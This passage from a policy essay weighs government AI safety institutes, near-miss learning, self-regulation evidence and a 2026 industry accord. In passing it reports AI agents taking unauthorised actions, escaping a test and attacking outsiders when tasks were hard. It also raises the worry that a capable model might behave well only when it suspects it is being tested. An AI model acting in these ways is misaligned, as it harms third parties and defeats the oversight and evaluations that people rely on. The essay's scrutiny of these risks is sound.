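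Parliament could make a simple improvement by requiring a British minister to respond to each of UK AISI's recommendations within 90 days, as the US Secretary of Transportation must for those of the National Transportation Safety Board. The minister would have to give reasons for any refusal and publish the exchange, with dangerous details removed. This would put no obligation on companies. It wouldn't guarantee action, since the Federal Aviation Administration hasn't always adopted the board's recommendations, but it would show people which warnings the government had received and what it had decided to do about them.

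AI developers can often make changes much faster than older industries. Train control took 50 years, and railways had to install equipment on thousands of locomotives, whereas OpenAI repaired two faults in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Persuading somebody to demand a change that the developer doesn't want to make is likely to take longer than making the change.

### Near misses as a substitute for disasters

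A defender of the analogy can reply that near misses can provide repeated cases with much less harm, so people don't have to wait for a catastrophe. Aviation already learns this way, through a confidential system NASA has run since 1976 in which pilots and controllers report mistakes and close calls. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. NASA has no regulatory power over the people who report, which makes them more willing to be honest.

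The agent incidents of 2026 fit this description fairly well, because they did little damage compared with a catastrophe and were numerous enough to reveal patterns, such as agents treating a hard task as a reason to attack outsiders.

They led to changes quickly by the standards of the older agencies. The US incident practices, OpenAI's live monitoring and Australia's plans for a law all followed within months. An institute didn't cause all of this, but the response suggests that a near miss can create some of the pressure that usually follows a disaster.

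The collision near Washington is a reason for caution, because many near misses preceded it. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial plane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The data existed, but the FAA didn't act on it, and the board later cited the FAA's failure to review such data among the causes of the accident. Years of close calls without a collision may even have made the arrangement seem safe.

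Near misses are also more informative about some catastrophes than others. When an agent escapes from a test and attacks a company, the incident involves several of the same steps as an escape that does enormous harm, so developers can learn from it. But when someone asks a model for help with a pathogen and fails in the laboratory, there may be no sign that a near miss occurred. And if a more capable model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, there could be fewer near misses even though the danger has increased.

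Near misses can replace disasters fairly well for hacking and for the cruder forms of loss of control, but poorly for biological weapons. A body also has to collect them, look for patterns and follow up on its advice. The NTSB runs a searchable public database of its recommendations and their status. An AI institute could start a similar one without new legal powers, using the incidents that developers have already disclosed.

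## The objection that powerless institutes legitimize self-regulation

An institute that achieves nothing wastes some money. Critics have a bigger worry, which is that an institute without legal powers could make a catastrophe more likely. Their objection combines four claims:

- The institute lets a government say that it is dealing with the risk.
- Developers cite the institute's tests as a sign that their models are safe.
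- The institute depends on developers for access, so it softens what it publishes about them.
- As a result, binding rules come later or are weaker than they would have been, and the risk rises.

The last claim describes a substitution effect, in which a voluntary arrangement makes binding rules less likely. It matters most for catastrophic risk, since a flattering press release does little harm if legislators act anyway. Even a scrupulous institute could have this effect by reducing the pressure on a government to legislate.

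There is good evidence from other fields that voluntary schemes can reduce the demand for law. In 2024 the governor of California cited the US institute when he vetoed a bill. There is little sign that UK AISI has softened its findings.

### The case against the voluntary model

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) is the most detailed early version of the criticism. The think tank published it six months after UK AISI's launch and based it on conversations with dozens of specialists. The report argued that voluntary access was already failing, because three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it had asked for. Testers with access could usually only send the model prompts and could not see its training data. A developer could also let them test one version and then sell another, which the think tank called "bait-and-switch". Many evaluators thought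 that current tests suited companies better than regulators or the public.

It objected mainly that UK AISI couldn't block a release or attach conditions to it. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute", and compared the arrangement to testing medicines against standards that only the manufacturer had set.

The think tank wanted to keep UK AISI and have it work with sector regulators. It also wanted a law compelling companies to hand over models, training data and documents. UK AISI and the regulators would be able to block dangerous releases. The think tank expected this to cost more than £100 million a year, which a levy on industry might pay for. In 2025 it proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including who decides what counts as safe and what powers of intervention regulators would have, according to MLex's *UK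 AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

The complaint about access looked outdated by 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic let UK AISI test prototypes with their safeguards removed, but it looked right again in September 2026. The claim that testing is meaningless without approval powers is too strong, because OpenAI fixed two serious faults in ChatGPT Agent within a business day though nobody could compel it to. But the think tank was mostly concerned with release decisions, and there is still no documented case of an institute changing one.

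### How voluntary restraint can forestall a law

Economists have studied the same worry about pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who can campaign for a law, though campaigning takes time and money. If firms voluntarily cut pollution a little, citizens have less to gain from a law and may decide that a campaign isn't worth the effort.

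In a simplified version with invented numbers, a law would give citizens protection worth 10 units, and campaigning for it would take effort worth 4 units. If the firms do nothing, citizens campaign and gain 6 units overall. If the firms voluntarily provide protection worth 6, a law would add only 4, which is no more than the effort of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. Citizens are as well off by their own reckoning as in the first case, but they have 6 units of protection instead of 10.

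An institute can change this calculation in two ways:

- It makes campaigning cheaper by publishing evidence that campaigners would otherwise have to gather. If the campaign costs only 1 unit, the firms have to provide 9 units of protection to prevent it.
- It can make voluntary protection look better than it is. If the firms provide 2 units but citizens believe it is 6 because government scientists are involved, there is no campaign and citizens are left with 2.

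So we can't tell from the model alone whether an institute helps, because that depends on whether its findings inform people more than its existence reassures them.

Maxwell and colleagues also used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their toxic releases when membership rose. This supports Araujo and colleagues' view that companies cooperate partly to avoid something worse. Another theoretical paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

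Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested experimentally whether people react this way. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. The 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

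In the two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, news that companies had changed their practices could also increase support for a law requiring those practices, depending on people's politics. Perhaps some people take a company's action as a sign that the problem is real and the solution is affordable.

None of these experiments involved a government institute, but one that did would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell half of a sample of voters or legislators that government scientists test new AI models, tell the other half nothing, and ask both halves about a proposed law.

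### What happened with Responsible Care

The best-studied case of self-regulation without penalties is Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies started in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Their trade association required every member to join. The programme set out more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets, and companies assessed their own progress.

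King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to chemicals whose spills had to be reported at smaller amounts. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

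Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Membership did not speed up improvement in any version of the analysis. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress that the programme had not caused.

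Gamper-Rabindran and Finger repeated the test in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that chose to join might have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution, so they predicted membership from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join but wouldn't directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. They too found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution relative to plant size by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

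This is strong evidence against letting an industry regulate itself, but an AI safety institute differs from Responsible Care in important ways. Companies don't run it, its staff do their own tests, and it can publish results that embarrass companies. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders." An institute's staff fit that description, but they can't impose penalties.

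After the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. In two cases the institute sent its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of them. An AI institute could likewise report its findings to a regulator with enforcement powers, if one existed.

An institute could be worse than an industry scheme in that it can reassure people more than its evidence justifies. People tend to discount what a trade association says about its members, but they may trust a government laboratory.

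### Institute tests as a credential

UK AISI has never claimed to certify models. When the British government founded the institute, it said the institute did not aim to designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Developers can gain from mentioning an institute's tests. When Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it wrote that the American and British institutes had tested the model before release. The next sentence gave Anthropic's own conclusion that its existing safety standard remained appropriate. Both statements were true, but a hurried reader could easily think the institutes had reached that conclusion.

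An institute's evaluation doesn't always make the developer look good. OpenAI disclosed UK AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's attacks before the institute did. A company that only wanted an endorsement would have left the finding out, or at least waited for the institute to disclose it first.

Developers have also cited their relationship with an institute in arguments about legislation, which is more serious than citing it in an announcement. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to suggest that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as the US centre. Developers can withdraw from an agreement with the centre, so California would have been accepting a voluntary commitment in place of a legal duty. The attempt largely failed, since SB 53, the law that the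 state passed the next month, contains no general exemption of this kind.

### Whether dependence softens the findings

If dependence on developers made UK AISI timid, we would expect it to avoid criticising OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs most. Its early publications fit that prediction. AISI says it had reported results for four language models from major companies by late 2024. But its main results, in May 2024, identified models only by colours, so readers learned that safeguards were easy to get around without learning which companies' safeguards they were.

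By 2026 the institute was naming companies in very unflattering reports. It attributed most of the unauthorised actions in its July accident to an Anthropic model, and it published the finding about GPT-6 Astra while access to new American models was in doubt. OpenAI still supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the bad publicity didn't end the institute's access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI the month after the accident report. There is no evidence that this was retaliation, since no other organisation outside the United States had the model either. But staff at an institute that had just criticised a company could hardly be certain of that, and they might be more cautious about criticising it next time.

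An institute can also soften its findings by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it tests 20 models, finds serious weaknesses in 10, and publishes all 10 good results but only 5 of the bad ones. Every report is accurate, but readers see weaknesses in a third of the models instead of half. Outsiders can't rule this out for UK AISI because its list of tested models is secret.

The US centre's record is harder to interpret. In September 2025 it published a harsh assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it later stopped releasing results about particular systems. If the objection is right, we would expect the centre to be frank about a foreign company and quiet about domestic ones. But we would expect the same from any body whose government has told it to promote American technology, as this one's has, and statutory power over developers wouldn't fix that problem.

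### Deferred laws and laws that passed

| Jurisdiction | Institute without legal powers | Binding rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Since November 2023 | None |
| United States (federal) | Since November 2023 | None |
| Japan | Since February 2024 | None with penalties |
| South Korea | Since November 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| European Union | None; the AI Office is a regulator | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
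| California | None of its own | SB 53, passed in 2025 |
| New York | None of its own | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | None of its own | Audit requirement of July 2026 |

The table gives the objection only weak support. South Korea is the only jurisdiction in it with both a powerless institute and binding rules, but there are just eight cases, and their politics differ widely. The EU had been working on the AI Act since well before anyone proposed an institute, though European governments didn't agree on it until December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States had announced their institutes. American states have legislated largely because Congress hasn't. Governments that dislike regulation may also prefer to set up an institute, in which case the institute results from their reluctance to regulate rather than causing it.

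The example that best supports the objection is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and pay for annual outside audits. The US institute announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, the same week the legislature passed the bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level.

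Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He mainly argued that it targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, but he also mentioned in his veto message that the US institute was developing guidance on national security risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. The law was later and weaker, as one would expect if the objection is right.

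Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even if the institute had not existed. Technology companies, investors and several members of Congress had lobbied hard against it, and he could have vetoed it without mentioning the institute. The bill's supporters also used the institute, since the bill would have required developers to consider its guidance.

Institutes also contributed indirectly to SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and the law's preamble credits their principles. Their report cites the International AI Safety Report, which UK AISI had helped coordinate. A similar link is hard to find for New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or for the audit requirement in Illinois. Legislators in both states seem to have passed these laws without much help from an institute, and the existence of institutes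 didn't stop them from legislating.

Voluntary practice can also lead to law. Before SB 53, leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks by choice, which made it easier for legislators to require them. The Tony Blair Institute recommended the same approach for Britain, with a narrow bill that builds on developers' existing voluntary commitments. But such a law may require little more than companies already do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that policymakers in the EU, Britain and the United States were incorporating evaluations into proposed rules, so weak voluntary tests could be written into law.

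Britain is the most worrying case. The UK government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a better understanding of the risks would "inform our regulatory framework". Three years later, the risks are much better understood, but there is still no such framework for frontier developers, and ministers pointed to UK AISI's work when they rejected an emergency shutdown power. However, press reports in 2025 mainly blamed the delay on the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration and on a dispute over copyright. UK AISI's evidence has since been more useful to those who want rules, including the Commons committee that proposed a regulator in November 2026.

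Even a small substitution effect would matter. In the earlier example of an institute that prepares for a future regulator, lowering the chance of regulation by about an eighth was enough to cancel the benefit. The available evidence can't rule out an effect of that size in Britain, though it makes one much less plausible in the EU or South Korea.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

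- Technical controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team: staff check whether the controls work and see that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator: an outside organisation assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent board members: it receives reports and oversees the controls.

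The accord names no government auditor or common testing method. It gives the US centre no stated role, even though four of the six signatories had testing agreements with the centre. Companies face no penalties and don't have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports.

#### Defenders and critics

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a more detailed defence published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions unanswered. Even an unpublished outside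 audit is more than some companies had before, and a board that has received a written warning will find it harder to plead ignorance in court.

Critics object that the companies decide nearly everything themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that they can still define how far their own oversight extends. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for the US government criticizes the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and he says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. He also thinks the pact does nothing about their commercial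 reasons to keep pushing ahead.

The choice of auditor is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they audit.

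#### What the accord means for the objection

The accord closely resembles Responsible Care. It describes procedures without setting a level of safety, and companies can choose how much to do. Nearly all the leading American developers signed it, and Malhotra and colleagues found that demand for regulation fell most when participation was that broad. Trump opposes federal legislation, so he has good reason to present the accord as sufficient.

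But the accord is poor evidence that institutes legitimize self-regulation, because the companies and the White House didn't use an institute. The president and six chief executives could give the accord legitimacy themselves. Closing the US centre would not have prevented it, and might have left even fewer people in government able to tell whether the companies' controls work.

The accord also hasn't ended demands for law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act bill to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. An association of business leaders called for mandatory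 incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The accord may have dampened these demands a little, but that is hard to judge from two months that also included new AI incidents.

Federal law could displace stronger state rules. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict. A bill that overrode stricter ones too, in exchange for voluntary testing by the US centre, would be a much clearer case of substitution than anything so far.

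### Replies to the objection

A good reply for most small states is that an institute can't displace a law that nobody was going to pass. Singapore is unlikely to ban an American model whatever its institute does, so the realistic alternative to the institute is no public testing at all. The reply also applies to the US government as long as the president opposes legislation. It is weaker in Britain and Australia, whose governments have promised binding rules.

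The reply also considers only domestic effects. A developer could cite its cooperation with a friendly institute in Singapore to argue against stricter rules in the EU or California. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven institutes established in the two years after UK AISI and describes them as a new model of governance. If other governments copied the model because it spared them from regulating, the substitution effect would spread to their countries too.

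Defenders of institutes also reply that legislators need evidence. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists sharing information with policymakers and others among the institute's three core functions. Without such a source, a parliament would depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose. Burnham could quote an official warning about control over AI because an institute had written one. But evidence helps only if legislators receive it, and they may not when an institute stops publishing.

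Finally, the critics' own proposals depend on the institute. A regulator with the power to block releases would need tests to judge whether a model was dangerous, and somebody would have to develop them. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts this, so its dispute with UK AISI's defenders is about how long a country should wait before adding legal powers.

### Design choices that would weaken the objection

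A government that isn't ready to regulate developers can still make its institute harder to use as an excuse. Several rules would help, and most of them bind the institute or its ministers instead of the companies:

- A statutory right to publish. The developer could have, say, 14 days to correct errors and 90 to repair dangerous faults, but neither it nor a minister could veto the report.
- A public record of access. For each important model, the institute would state when it asked for access, what it received and which version it tested. This would expose both selective publication and bait-and-switch. If a foreign government had blocked the access, the record would say so, and the developer wouldn't get the blame.
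- A ban on endorsement. Agreements with developers would forbid them to suggest that the institute had approved a model. Any company that mentioned a test would have to link to the institute's own summary, including what it hadn't tested.
- No substitute for compliance. A legislature would specify that a voluntary agreement with an institute doesn't satisfy a legal duty.
- A trigger for legislation. After a failure that the government had defined in advance, such as a refusal of access, ministers would have to introduce a bill or explain to Parliament within 60 days why they hadn't.

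These rules might lead developers to offer less access, because they give it partly to look responsible and could no longer advertise it. An institute in a small country would probably lose the most access, since it has little else to offer developers. It could start with only the ban on endorsement, because a company that gives access to find faults loses nothing under that rule.

The trigger is the most useful rule for a country like Britain and the hardest to get a government to accept. Ministers could still break the promise, but they would have to do so publicly, and the institute's record of refused access would show when the trigger had been met.
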